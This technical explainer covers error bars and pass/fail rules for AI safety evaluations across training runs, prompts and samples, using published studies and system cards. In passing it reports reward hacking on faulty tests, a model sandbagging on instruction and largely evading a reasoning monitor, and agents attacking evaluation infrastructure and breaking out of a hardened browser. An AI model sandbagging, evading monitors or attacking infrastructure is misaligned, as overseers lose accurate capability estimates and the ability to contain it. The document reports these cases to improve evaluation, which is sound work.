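Differences between training runs, prompts and sampled answers are partly chance, so a claim about a training recipe needs one error bar that covers all three. Gaps between user groups are results to report separately. Suppose a developer trains four models with the same recipe and gives each the same 500 prompts, with 10 sampled answers per prompt. The failure rates are 4.0%, 5.5%, 7.0% and 9.5%. The average over all 20,000 answers is 6.5%, and the error bar should show how far that could be from the recipe's true average.

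### The variance of an average over runs, prompts and answers

With $R$ runs, $I$ prompts that all runs share, and $K$ answers to each prompt from each run, the variance of the overall average is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar p) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{I} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}\times\text{prompt}}}{R\,I} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{sampling}}}{R\,I\,K}$$

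- The run term covers differences in how often the models fail overall. Only more training runs reduce it.
- The prompt term exists because some prompts provoke failures in every run. More runs don't reduce it, since they all answer the same prompts.
- The run-by-prompt term covers weak spots that belong to one run, such as a role-play prompt that works on the second model and on none of the others. It shrinks with more runs and with more prompts.
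- The sampling term covers the random draws behind each answer, and more of anything reduces it.

With a single run, $R$ is 1 and the first term is the full between-run variance. A million prompts would leave it unchanged.

The variances in this example are in squared percentage points. At these failure rates, the variance of single answers within a run is about 600. We assume that 300 of this comes from sampling, 240 from prompts and 60 from the run-by-prompt term. The prompt and run-by-prompt figures imply a correlation of 0.8 between two runs' failure rates on individual prompts, close to the 0.81 that Chang and colleagues measured. Their models failed much more often, so our split is only a plausible guess. The variance of the four failure rates is 5.5, of which 0.18 comes from the run-by-prompt and sampling terms and the remaining 5.32 from differences between runs.

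| Term | Variance | Divided by | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 5.32 | 4 | 1.330 |
| Prompt | 240 | 500 | 0.480 |
| Run-by-prompt | 60 | 2,000 | 0.030 |
| Sampling | 300 | 20,000 | 0.015 |

The total is 1.855, so the standard error is 1.36 points. The run variance is by far the smallest of the four, but it contributes more to the total than the other three combined because it is divided by the number of runs, which is only four.

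If every run answers every prompt equally often, evaluators can get the same result without estimating the four variances:

$$SE^2 = \frac{s^2_{\text{runs}}}{R} + \frac{s^2_{\text{prompts}}}{I} - \frac{s^2_{\text{rest}}}{R\,I}$$

Here $s^2_{\text{runs}}$ is the variance of the run averages and $s^2_{\text{prompts}}$ is the variance of the prompt averages. $s^2_{\text{rest}}$ is the sum of the squared leftovers divided by $(R-1)(I-1)$, where each leftover is the share of unsafe answers for one run and prompt, minus that run's average and that prompt's average, plus the overall average. The last term is subtracted because the first two both include this leftover variation. In the example, 5.5/4 + 262.5/500 − 90/2,000 is again 1.855. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), which compares several language models' scores of the same texts, uses the same kind of calculation and notes that with complete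 data it agrees with the standard fitting method for mixed models.

The formula can include more levels. If a study post-trains each of several base models with two seeds, the base model replaces the run in the formula, and a smaller term for post-training is added at the level below. The formula has no term for the consistent errors of a single judge. For fixed choices such as the judge, Messing recommends reporting how much the result changes under another choice, next to the main estimate.

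### Three intervals from the same answers

Treating the 20,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.17 points and a 95% interval of 6.5% ± 0.3 points. This interval is far too narrow because each model's 5,000 answers come from the same training run, but the calculation treats them as if they came from 5,000 different runs. Three of the four observed failure rates differ from the average by at least one point, which a reader of "6.5% ± 0.3" would not expect.

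Taking the run as the unit of analysis means reducing each of the four runs to one number and calculating the interval from those numbers. Their standard deviation is 2.35 points, so the standard error is 2.35/√4 = 1.17 points. With four values the multiplier is 3.18 instead of 1.96. The 95% interval is 6.5% ± 3.7 points, or about 2.8% to 10.2%.

That interval covers the run, run-by-prompt and sampling terms but not the prompt term, because all four runs answered the same 500 prompts. It suits a claim about the recipe's average on those prompts. For a claim about other prompts of the same kind, the standard error is the full 1.36 points, and with the same multiplier the interval is about 2.2% to 10.8%.

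Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, analysed the general version of this problem, in which the data form a large table with many gaps. A calculation that treats the entries as independent underestimates the variance that comes from rows by a factor of roughly the number of entries that share a row, averaged over all entries. In Owen's film-rating example, that number was about 646 for customers and 56,200 for films.

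Similar errors occur at the level of individual answers. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) collected five answers to each of 99 programming problems from 16 models. Pooling all the answers typically gave an interval about half as wide as it should have been for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for a claim about those 99 problems. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were too close to separate.

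### Predicting the next run

The interval of 2.8% to 10.2% describes the average of all models the recipe could produce. A developer who plans to train a fifth model needs a prediction interval, which also includes the distance of a single run from that average:

$$\bar p \pm t\,s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{R}} = 6.5 \pm 3.18 \times 2.35 \times 1.12 = 6.5 \pm 8.3$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the run averages and $t$ is the multiplier. The interval runs from −1.8% to 14.8%, but a failure rate can't be negative.

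The usual remedy is to calculate the interval on the log-odds scale, where $p$ becomes $\log(p/(1-p))$. The four rates become −3.18, −2.84, −2.59 and −2.25, with an average of −2.72 and a standard deviation of 0.39. The same formula gives an interval from −4.11 to −1.32, which converts back to about 1.6% to 21%.

The upper end of the interval is more than twice the worst rate observed, mostly because there were only four runs. With the same average and spread on the log-odds scale, ten runs would give an interval of about 2.5% to 14%, and an unlimited number would give about 3% to 12%.

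Both calculations assume a bell curve, and four runs are too few to show whether that is true. Based on ranks alone, which don't require this assumption, a fifth run has a one-in-five chance of being worse than 9.5% and only a three-in-five chance of landing between 4.0% and 9.5%. This is the same method as in the earlier example with three runs. All these results are for the same 500 prompts, and new prompts would add a little more uncertainty.

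### Resampling runs and prompts

Bootstrap methods resample the data instead of assuming a bell curve. The Multi-Bootstrap of Sellam and colleagues draws seeds and test examples separately, each with replacement, and averages over that combination. It repeats this thousands of times, and the spread of the averages shows the uncertainty from both sources. Owen's pigeonhole bootstrap resamples the rows and columns of a table in the same way and tends to slightly overestimate the variance when the table is large.

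Resampling the seeds as well as the users can change a conclusion. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026) trained its models with five seeds on data from individual participants and households. In one comparison, averaging over the seeds and resampling only the households gave an effect of 0.0037 with an interval from 0.0004 to 0.0075. When the resampling included the seeds, the interval ran from −0.0031 to 0.0128, and the paper reports no effect.

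With very few runs, the bootstrap interval is too narrow. Four runs can be drawn with replacement from the four in the example in only 256 ways, and the middle 95% of the resulting averages run from about 4.8% to 8.5%. The ordinary calculation gives 2.8% to 10.2%. The bootstrap is narrower because it can only reuse the four observed rates and has no equivalent of the ordinary calculation's larger multiplier. Sellam and colleagues had 25 seeds, which makes this problem much smaller.

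The method also handles paired designs. Suppose the developer applies a new safety training method to the same four base models, and the failure rates fall to 3.0%, 4.5%, 5.5% and 8.0%. The improvements are 1.0, 1.0, 1.5 and 1.5 percentage points, which average 1.25 points, with an interval from 0.8 to 1.7 calculated from these differences. If the second set of models came from different base models, the developer would have to treat the two sets as independent, and the interval would run from about −2.6 to 5.1. Reusing the base models cancels the large differences between them, so the developer can detect the improvement with four pairs but not with four unrelated models per method.

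### Redoing the error bars in "Shallow Beliefs"

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, show how to check a result using the training run as the unit of analysis. They used reinforcement learning to train a 70-billion-parameter model on coding problems with faulty tests, so that it learned to cheat the tests instead of solving the problems. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, and they tested whether they could prevent it by first training the model on synthetic documents that describe such cheating as acceptable. They ran the reinforcement learning five times without the documents and four times with them, then scored every model on ten measures of misalignment.

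The documents made the results worse. The main figure's error bars come from test samples pooled across the runs, which can underestimate the variation between runs, according to an appendix. The appendix therefore shows one score per run as a dot, with recalculated intervals. Higher scores are worse, and the four runs with the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55, while the five without scored 0.25 to 0.36. Every run with the documents therefore did worse than every run without them.

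They then used an exact permutation test. If the documents had no effect, any four of the nine scores would be equally likely to be the ones with the documents. There are 126 ways to choose four scores from nine, and the actual choice gives the largest difference between the group averages, so the p-value is 1/126, or 0.008. When they left out one measure on which the documents had raised misalignment even before the reinforcement learning, the p-value rose to 0.016, because one other choice then gave at least as large a difference.

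The number of runs limits how small such a p-value can be. For two groups of equal size, the mirror image of the best split always gives an equally large difference, so the minimum is 2 divided by the number of splits:

| Runs per group | Possible splits | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 and 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 and 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

With three runs per recipe, this test can't reach the usual 0.05 threshold, however large the gap is. A t-test on the same six numbers can, but only because it assumes that each recipe's results follow a normal distribution. Paired comparisons have a similar limit. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* notes that its p-value can't fall below 0.0625 with five seeds, even if all five show a difference in the same direction. That is the chance that five coin tosses all land on the same side.

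A small p-value here supports a claim only about the steps the researchers repeated. The paper refers to a single document-trained model, so the four runs apparently share it, and the p-value of 0.008 doesn't account for the chance that this model was unusual. Repeating the document training with a few new seeds would show whether it was.

### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model estimates all the levels together. For failure rates, a simple version is

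$$\log\frac{p_{ri}}{1-p_{ri}} = \mu + u_r + b_i + c_{ri}$$

where $\mu$ is the recipe's overall tendency to fail, $u_r$ is the deviation of run $r$, $b_i$ is the effect of prompt $i$, and $c_{ri}$ is the extra effect of that run on that prompt. The deviations $u_r$ come from a bell curve with standard deviation $\tau$. NIST's mixed model for a fixed set of models, described earlier, has no such distribution of runs. Here it is the main result, because $\mu$ and $\tau$ together determine the forecast for the next run.

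HiBayES (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) is the UK AI Security Institute's framework for such models. Its examples have levels for models, subject areas and tasks, but an evaluator would have to add one for training runs. HiBayES is Bayesian, so every unknown quantity needs a prior, and the result is a distribution of plausible values for each. It uses partial pooling, which hardly matters in the four-run example. There, 5,000 answers per model give precise estimates, so the 9.5% would move only to about 9.4%.

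The prior for $\tau$ does matter, because four runs contain little information about it. In an example with two subject areas, Luettgau and colleagues give the spread between areas a half-normal prior with scale 0.1 on the log-odds scale. This prior covers only positive values and favours those near zero. The model they tested got 47% of coding questions and 84% of reasoning questions right, a difference of about 1.8 on that scale. With thousands of questions, the data easily overrode the prior for the two areas themselves. Four runs can't do the same for $\tau$. Treating their measured rates as exact and using a flat prior for $\mu$ gives these intervals:

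| Assumption about the spread between runs | 95% interval for a fifth run |
|---|---|
| No prior (the calculation above) | 1.6% to 21% |
| Half-normal prior, scale 0.5 | 2.1% to 17% |
| Half-normal prior, scale 0.1 | 3.6% to 10% |

Every row uses the same data. A developer who copied the prior of 0.1 from a published example would report a worst case half that of the first row, with no evidence for the lower figure.

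Luettgau and colleagues recommend a prior predictive check, in which the evaluator simulates data from the prior before looking at the results. For a recipe with a typical failure rate of 6%, a scale of 0.1 implies that 95% of runs fall between about 5% and 7%, while a scale of 0.5 implies about 2% to 16%. Anyone who has seen a seed study can judge which range is more realistic. After fitting the model, the evaluator should repeat the analysis with a wider prior and report both results if they differ much. If the prior came from an earlier recipe's runs, the evaluator should state that in the report.

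The evaluator can also check the computation. The software explores the possible values with several independent chains of random steps, and the chains should agree. The statistic $\hat R$, which compares the chains, should be close to 1, and the software should give few or no warnings about divergences, which are steps where the calculation broke down. The evaluator can then simulate new data from the fitted model and see whether they resemble the real results. None of these checks shows that the prior was reasonable, since a bad prior can pass every convergence check.

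The choice of statistical model also depends on how success rates are distributed across tasks. In tests of AI agents on GAIA, a set of 165 multi-step tasks, Luettgau and colleagues found that agents usually either passed all their attempts at a task or failed all of them. A beta-binomial model, which allows success rates to cluster near 0 and 1, predicted the results better than an ordinary binomial model. Refusal prompts that almost always or almost never work may also call for a beta-binomial model.

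They recommend treating two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies completely inside the other's, which is risky with few runs. For example, three erratic runs could give a recipe an interval of 1% to 30%, which is so wide that a much safer recipe would look equivalent. To claim that two recipes are equally safe, the evaluator should decide in advance how large a difference would matter and check that the interval for the difference excludes a difference that large.

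### What a share of variance can hide

In *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023) use linear mixed models, which need no explicit prior, to divide the variance of test scores among its sources. They reran a published method for training a model to summarise news articles. On ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, the method's best version scored 44.41 and the best baseline scored 44.09. When they averaged over all 30 combinations of the paper's settings and five seeds, the method scored 42.21, below the baseline's 44.15.

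Most of that loss came from one setting, the strength of a penalty that keeps the model close to its original state. It accounted for 15.0% of the variance in the scores of individual summaries, while the seed accounted for 0.7%. Hagmann and colleagues call the seed's contribution negligible, which is true for individual summaries but not for the average score. Averaging over thousands of summaries removes most of the variation between summaries but none of the variation between seeds. Hagmann and colleagues' estimate of the seed variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, more than three times the best version's 0.32-point lead. Similarly, runs in the four-run example account for less than 1% of the variance of single answers but most of the uncertainty in the average.

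This also limits their reliability coefficient, the share of the total variance due to differences between test items. For ROUGE-1 it was 55.8%, which they call moderate. A high coefficient means that the same items get high or low scores every time, not that the average is precise. A safety test with a few very effective jailbreaks could have a high coefficient and a very uncertain failure rate.

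They compare two methods by fitting two statistical models, one with a shared average and one with a separate average for each method, and testing whether the second fits significantly better. The models they write out include a random effect for each test item but none for the training run. An evaluator making a claim about training recipes should add a random effect for the run, because otherwise thousands of answers from one unlucky run will be counted as independent evidence.

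Mixed-effects models are most useful when several factors vary at once. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models rate lessons from classroom transcripts, using several prompts and seven rating tasks. They compared the ratings with how much the pupils later learned. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the variance in the errors, so switching to another of these models would have helped little.

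### When to show the runs and skip the model

With three to five runs, plotting one dot per run beside the average and its interval is usually better than fitting a hierarchical model. The plot shows all the available information about the spread and doesn't depend on a prior. It also reveals patterns that a bell curve would hide. Rates of 4%, 4%, 5% and 13%, for instance, have the same average as the four in the example, but they suggest a recipe that usually works and occasionally goes wrong. A fitted $\tau$ would not accurately describe either the three good runs or the bad one.

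A statistical model becomes worthwhile when there are about ten or more runs, when some runs cover only part of the test, or when the report needs estimates for many languages or kinds of request. The report should still plot each run's result as a dot so that readers can check the model's assumption about how runs differ.

### Splitting a fixed budget

Once a pilot has given rough values for the four variances, the formula shows what each way of spending more would achieve. These are the results for the example:

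| Runs | Prompts | Answers per prompt and run | Total answers | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 2.45 |
| 1 | 50,000 | 10 | 500,000 | 2.31 |
| 4 | 500 | 10 | 20,000 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 500 | 20 | 40,000 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 5 | 20,000 | 1.26 |
| 8 | 500 | 1 | 4,000 | 1.11 |

Eight runs with one answer per prompt give a smaller standard error than four runs with ten, even though they use a fifth as many answers. The multiplier also falls from 3.18 to 2.36, so the interval shrinks from about ± 4.3 points to ± 2.6. Doubling the number of answers per prompt makes no visible difference.

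Runs are expensive, though. If a run costs $c_{\text{run}}$ and a prompt costs $c_{\text{prompt}}$, and the small terms are ignored, the best ratio of prompts to runs is

$$\frac{I}{R} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}\;c_{\text{run}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}\;c_{\text{prompt}}}}$$

With the variances in the example, four runs and 500 prompts are the best split if one run costs about as much as 350 prompts. A new pretraining run costs far more than that, so a developer who has to pretrain should pay for a decent set of prompts and spend the rest of the budget on runs. Repeating only the post-training is much cheaper. If the claim is about one base model, extra post-training runs are often a better use of money than a larger test.

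Repeated answers come last. For a single model, Zhou and colleagues give the best number of answers per prompt as

$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{within}}\;c_{\text{prompt}}}{V_{\text{between}}\;c_{\text{answer}}}}$$

using the within-prompt and between-prompt variances from the section on fixed models. In the example both are 300, so if writing and checking a prompt costs as much as 100 answers, the best number is 10. With four runs on the same prompts it falls to about 3, because every prompt already gets answers from four models.

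On their programming problems, even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the interval by only 14% for the typical model and 23% at most, because about 80% of problems had the same result all five times. They used a low temperature of 0.3, and refusals at temperature 1 may vary more. They still recommend collecting two or three answers per prompt in a pilot, because one answer isn't enough to estimate how much of the variance comes from sampling. For the same reason, a pilot for a claim about a recipe needs at least two training runs. Two runs give only a very rough estimate of between-run variance, so the developer should recalculate the split after the third or fourth.

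## Deciding whether a safety limit is met

Evaluators still have to turn an interval into a yes or no. Suppose a company will use a training recipe only if the models it produces fail on fewer than 10% of test prompts. The four runs from the previous section failed on 4.0%, 5.5%, 7.0% and 9.5%, an average of 6.5%, so all four pass. Another recipe, with runs at 6.0%, 6.3%, 6.7% and 7.0%, has the same average and also passes. But if failure rates follow a bell curve on the log-odds scale, a fifth run has about a one-in-six chance of exceeding 10% with the first recipe and about a one-in-200 chance with the second.

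### Four rules for the same limit

The policy in the example doesn't specify how to treat the spread between runs. Four rules are common, and they lead to different conclusions about whether the first recipe meets the limit.

| Rule | Verdict on the four runs | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| The average is below 10% | Pass (6.5%) | Accepts recipes that regularly produce runs above the limit |
| The upper confidence bound for the average is below 10% | Fail (10.2%) | Rejects good recipes when there are few runs |
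| Every tested run is below 10% | Pass (highest 9.5%) | Accepts bad recipes when there are few runs |
| The worst user group is below 10% | Unknown without a breakdown by group | Raises false alarms when there are many small groups, and misses bad groups with little data |

If the first recipe's true average and spread matched those of the four runs, about 9% of its runs would exceed the limit, but the rule based on the average would still accept it.

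The upper-bound rule counts uncertainty against the developer. Four runs with this spread pass only if they average less than about 6.3%, and a recipe with a true average of 5%, half the limit, would fail about one time in five. The verdict also depends on which 95% bound is used. The 10.2% is the upper end of a two-sided interval. A one-sided bound uses a multiplier of 2.35 instead of 3.18 and comes to 9.3%, which passes. Both are standard, so the policy has to specify one before anyone sees the results. With many runs, the bound approaches the average, and the rule has the same weakness as the average rule.

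The every-run rule gives developers an incentive to test fewer runs. If one run in ten exceeds the limit, the recipe passes 90% of the time with one run, 66% with four and 35% with ten. The rule therefore needs a fixed number of runs. Each run's result is also only an estimate. The 9.5% has a standard error of about 1 point as an estimate of the rate on new prompts of the same kind, so that model's true rate could well be above the limit.

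The worst-group rule can produce both false alarms and misses. In the earlier example of 20 groups with 100 conversations each and a true rate of 5%, at least one group will have an observed rate of 10% or more about 44% of the time. But a group with a true rate of 12% and only 30 conversations will have an observed rate below 10% about 28% of the time. Using an upper confidence bound for each group prevents most of the misses but causes more false alarms.

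To support a claim about one released model, it makes sense to combine an upper bound for that model with one for each important user group. None of the four rules is enough to support a claim about the next model, because none puts an upper bound on the chance that the next training run fails.

### The chance that a further run fails

That chance comes from the same calculation as the prediction interval. On the log-odds scale, the 10% limit is −2.20, and the four runs average −2.72 with a standard deviation of 0.39. The limit is 0.52 above the average, and the typical error in predicting a fifth run is $0.39\sqrt{1+1/4} \approx 0.44$. Dividing 0.52 by 0.44 gives about 1.18, and a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of runs) has 16% of its probability above that value.

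The 16% is a rough figure. It would be 14% without the log-odds scale, and the earlier estimate, which used only ranks, was a one-in-five chance of exceeding 9.5%.

If the average and spread stayed the same, the 16% risk would fall to 12% after ten runs and 9% after an unlimited number. A little over half of the risk therefore comes from the recipe itself, and the rest comes from uncertainty about its average and spread.

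The fifth run has roughly a one in six chance of breaking the company's own limit. That would delay the release if evaluators test the run first, but if the developer reuses the old safety result, the company would release a model that breaks its limit. Repeated retraining adds to the risk. After four more runs, the worst of all eight is as likely to be a new run as one of the original four.

### Which checkpoint's score to use

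When a developer picks the checkpoint with the lowest failure rate, the selection effect makes the model look safer than it is. In tests of dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, a higher score indicates greater danger, so picking the highest score is the cautious choice.

Suppose ten checkpoints can each complete 50% of 100 hacking tasks. If the errors in their scores are independent, the highest score will typically be about 58%. If the policy requires extra safeguards above 55%, the developer will add safeguards that the model doesn't need. That costs money and inconveniences some users, but it is a much better mistake than reporting a failure rate of 3.3% when the true rate is 5%.

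OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) follows this principle in several places. In a biology test on predicting how mutations change a human protein, Astra scored 0.40 and a "helpful-only" version, trained to answer requests that the normal model refuses, scored 0.35. OpenAI compares the higher score with its threshold of 0.60. In a test of software exploits, a model gets credit for whatever it achieves across five attempts. For jailbreaks, OpenAI counts the worst result instead, so a model that faces several attacks passes only if it withstands all of them.

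Refusals can hide a capability too. On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, below the 80% threshold. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct, the score rose to 90.00%, above the threshold.

Even the highest score may understate what the model can do. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound because better prompting or further training could bring out more ability. A model could also deliberately underperform, or sandbag. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to evade detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the sandbagged answers. This isn't evidence that Astra sandbags without being told to, but if every checkpoint did, the highest score would be too low.

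Whether a result errs on the side of caution also depends on which version of the model was tested. Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5 for expert red-teaming and for its automated tests on known biological weapons. It expected the final model to have broadly similar capabilities in these areas but didn't compare the two directly. If the final model was more capable, those results understated the risk.

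### No serious fault in *n* runs

Some faults are so serious that one faulty run is one too many, and then the important number is the share of runs that have the fault. Suppose that share is $q$ and the test always detects the fault. The chance that $n$ independent runs are all clean is $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $q$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$q_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

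| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the share of faulty runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | just under 5% |

So a training recipe could produce more faulty models than sound ones and still give three clean runs. No developer will pretrain a large model 59 times, so counting clean runs alone can't show that a serious fault is rare across runs.

The bound is a pessimistic value rather than a forecast. If every value of $q$ was equally likely before the test, then after $n$ clean runs the chance that the next run is faulty is $1/(n+2)$, which is 20% for three clean runs and 8% for ten. A developer who understands what causes the fault may have good reasons to expect a lower chance, but those reasons must come from evidence other than the three runs.

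Tests also miss faults. If a test detects the fault in only half of the faulty runs, the upper bound on the share of faulty runs doubles. Ten clean results are then consistent with up to 52% of runs being faulty, and three are consistent with any share.

Testing more prompts per training run makes a faulty run easier to detect, but it doesn't replace testing more runs. If a model answers a thousand independent prompts safely, its failure rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. If that model comes from the only run tested, the upper bound on the share of faulty runs is still 95% at the same confidence level.

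OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a test in which the model made no attempts at a prohibited attack. OpenAI built the test after its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cyber evaluation in July 2026. The model faces extremely hard tasks and can try to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Unless the number of tests was tiny, this is convincing evidence that Astra attempts such attacks less often than Sol, but it is weaker evidence that Astra never would. A model that attempts an attack 3% of the time would make no attempts in 100 tests about one time in twenty. In a later note in its system card, OpenAI similarly warns that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

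### One fault reaches every user

Random differences between sampled answers largely cancel out across a large user population. If a model fails in 1% of independent conversations, a million conversations will produce 10,000 failures, give or take a few hundred. A fault in the weights doesn't cancel out, because everyone uses the same weights.

Suppose 5% of a recipe's training runs produce a model with a serious fault, and a service has a million users. If each user had a separately trained model, about 50,000 people would get a faulty one, with a standard deviation of about 218. With one shared model, there is a 95% chance that nobody is affected and a 5% chance that all million users are. The expected number of affected users is 50,000 in both cases, but with a shared model the standard deviation is about 218,000.

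The expected number of failures may be all that matters for minor faults, but severe faults are worse when they are shared across users. Hospitals, police and the developer's own support staff can prepare for a steady trickle of incidents, but not for the same failure everywhere on the same day. A user who discovers a jailbreak can also publish it, and it will then probably work for everyone else.

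A developer that tests the shared model before release would notice common faults but could miss rare ones. If a fault shows up in one conversation in 10,000, a test with 1,000 independent conversations has only about a 10% chance of triggering it. A service with ten million conversations a day would trigger it about 1,000 times daily. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 or higher with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 conversations of the relevant kind without the fault.

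An advantage of sharing one model is that a corrected version also reaches everyone at once. This makes monitoring after release worthwhile, provided the harm is tolerable until a correction arrives. A correction doesn't help with weights that people have already downloaded or stolen.

### When the evidence falls on both sides of the limit

For dangerous capabilities, developers usually have a few tests that disagree, and the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of capability, High and Critical. OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each automated test in advance, but crossing it doesn't by itself determine that a model has reached a level. A group of OpenAI leaders weighs all the evidence and can find that the model has reached the level, find that it hasn't, or recommend more research. If a model seems likely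 to reach a level, OpenAI starts work on safeguards before making a formal decision.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had made this decision the night before, based on preliminary results from the previous few days. Its earlier models had been at the High level.

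Because the question was still unresolved, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and arranged for outside testing. These steps were less drastic than the 2025 framework's rule for models that have reached Critical, which required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified suitable safeguards.

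By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, mainly because of what Astra did in testing rather than because error bars had narrowed. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen those flaws in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. While working on it, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. A few successes like these show that a model has an ability, which even many failed attempts can't rule out.

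Anthropic similarly put the burden of proof on showing safety when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy required stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3, for any model that had reached a capability threshold or that Anthropic had not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" it. Anthropic hadn't determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections but applied them anyway, and said it might remove them if further tests came out well. This is the upper-bound rule without a number for "sufficiently far".

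The precaution was practical because the protections were ready. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had begun work on them to prepare for future models, although its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need them. A developer that hasn't prepared protections has to either delay release or read the evidence optimistically.

Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, was borderline on two thresholds. For help with known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether the model had crossed the threshold, and treated it as if it had. For new kinds of weapons, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It still added new classifiers (programs that block risky requests) to the general-access version,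 which was more than the classification required.

The human trials behind that judgment were small. In an exercise on protecting crops from disease, all six teams used the model, and two of the three teams of general biologists beat all three teams of specialists. Anthropic takes this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The result is consistent with that, since generalists would take the top two places one time in five if the two kinds of team were equally good. But six teams are too few to rule out an advantage for specialists.

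Another trial gave evidence in the other direction. Five teams planned a catastrophic biological scenario with the model's help, and every plan had critical gaps. By the formula for clean runs, this result still allows up to a 45% chance that the next team's plan would have no critical gaps. Because the evidence was this thin in both directions, adding the safeguards was the right decision whether or not the model had crossed the threshold.

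Developers can sometimes compare a model with an earlier one instead of making a fresh judgment. In July 2026, Anthropic noted that Claude Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose risks it had already assessed. This argument works better for capabilities than for refusals, because a less capable model can comply with harmful requests that the more capable one refuses.

Developers acknowledge that precaution has drawbacks. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. Precaution may also reduce the attention given to measurement. Anthropic says in its system card that it may analyse a threshold in less detail when the safeguards for it are already in place. That is reasonable as long as the safeguards work, but it leaves outsiders with less information if the safeguards fail.

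### Conclusions that survive and conclusions that don't

Large effects that appear in every run usually persist when a model is retrained. Fine-tuning on harmless data raised the failure rate in every combination that Fraser and colleagues tried, and no plausible seed would reverse that result. The gap should be several times the standard deviation between runs and in the same direction in each run.

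A gap between two models' scores can be too large to be chance and still give a misleading comparison of their safety. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. In the studies described earlier, changing the training seed moved refusal rates by less than 8 points, so seed variation is unlikely to explain this 32.5-point gap, although those studies used far smaller models. But OpenAI's fixed jailbreak prompts come from attacker models that were instructed to defeat its past models. If the cyber prompts come from that set, GPT-5.6 Sol's low score partly reflects how OpenAI made the test.

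Small gaps between models, and rankings of models, often change from one training run to another. When Chang and colleagues compared two training recipes using a single model from each, nearly a quarter of the comparisons put the recipes in the wrong order. The Astra system card reports "a new high" of 0.728 on an outside test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, compared with 0.726 for the previous model. A developer could reasonably conclude from these scores that both models are good at evading the checks, but not that one is better.

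Verdicts close to a limit are just as fragile, even when they look clear. Astra scored an adjusted 45.37% on a test of laboratory protocols, below the threshold of 54%. With 108 questions, the standard error could be as large as 4.8 points, and a 95% interval would just reach the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain because it is based on the scores of only 19 scientists. The verdict on this test made no difference, since the other three biology tests for the High level were above their thresholds and OpenAI treated the model as High.

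The absence of a rare behaviour is the least secure conclusion, because it depends on how many training runs and prompts were tested. A confirmed serious failure is much harder to overturn. If one training run in ten produces a model that deceives its testers, the training recipe has been shown to produce that fault, even though the nine clean runs are evidence that it doesn't do so every time.

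## Writing the report and checking someone else's

Unless evaluators disclose how they got a result near a safety limit, readers can't judge whether it would stay on the same side of the limit after a retest or a retraining. For example, "The model fails on 3.2% of prompts" doesn't identify the model or the prompts, or show how much the 3.2% would change in a repeat test.

### The disclosure list

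For most safety results, an entry needs eight items, in this order:

1. The target of the claim. It determines which differences count as noise.
2. The exact version tested, with its safeguards and settings, and whether it is the version people use. One product name can cover several sets of weights.
3. How the developer chose that version. If the reported score decided the choice, the score is flattering.
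4. The number of training runs, and which seeds differed between them. Nobody can estimate between-run variance from one run.
5. The number and source of the prompts, and the number of answers to each. For a claim about other prompts of the same kind, new prompts are usually worth more than repeated answers.
6. What the error bar is, and which sources of variation it covers. "± 1 point" is a much stronger claim as a 95% interval than as one standard error.
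7. Results for each important user group, with counts. The average can hide a badly served group.
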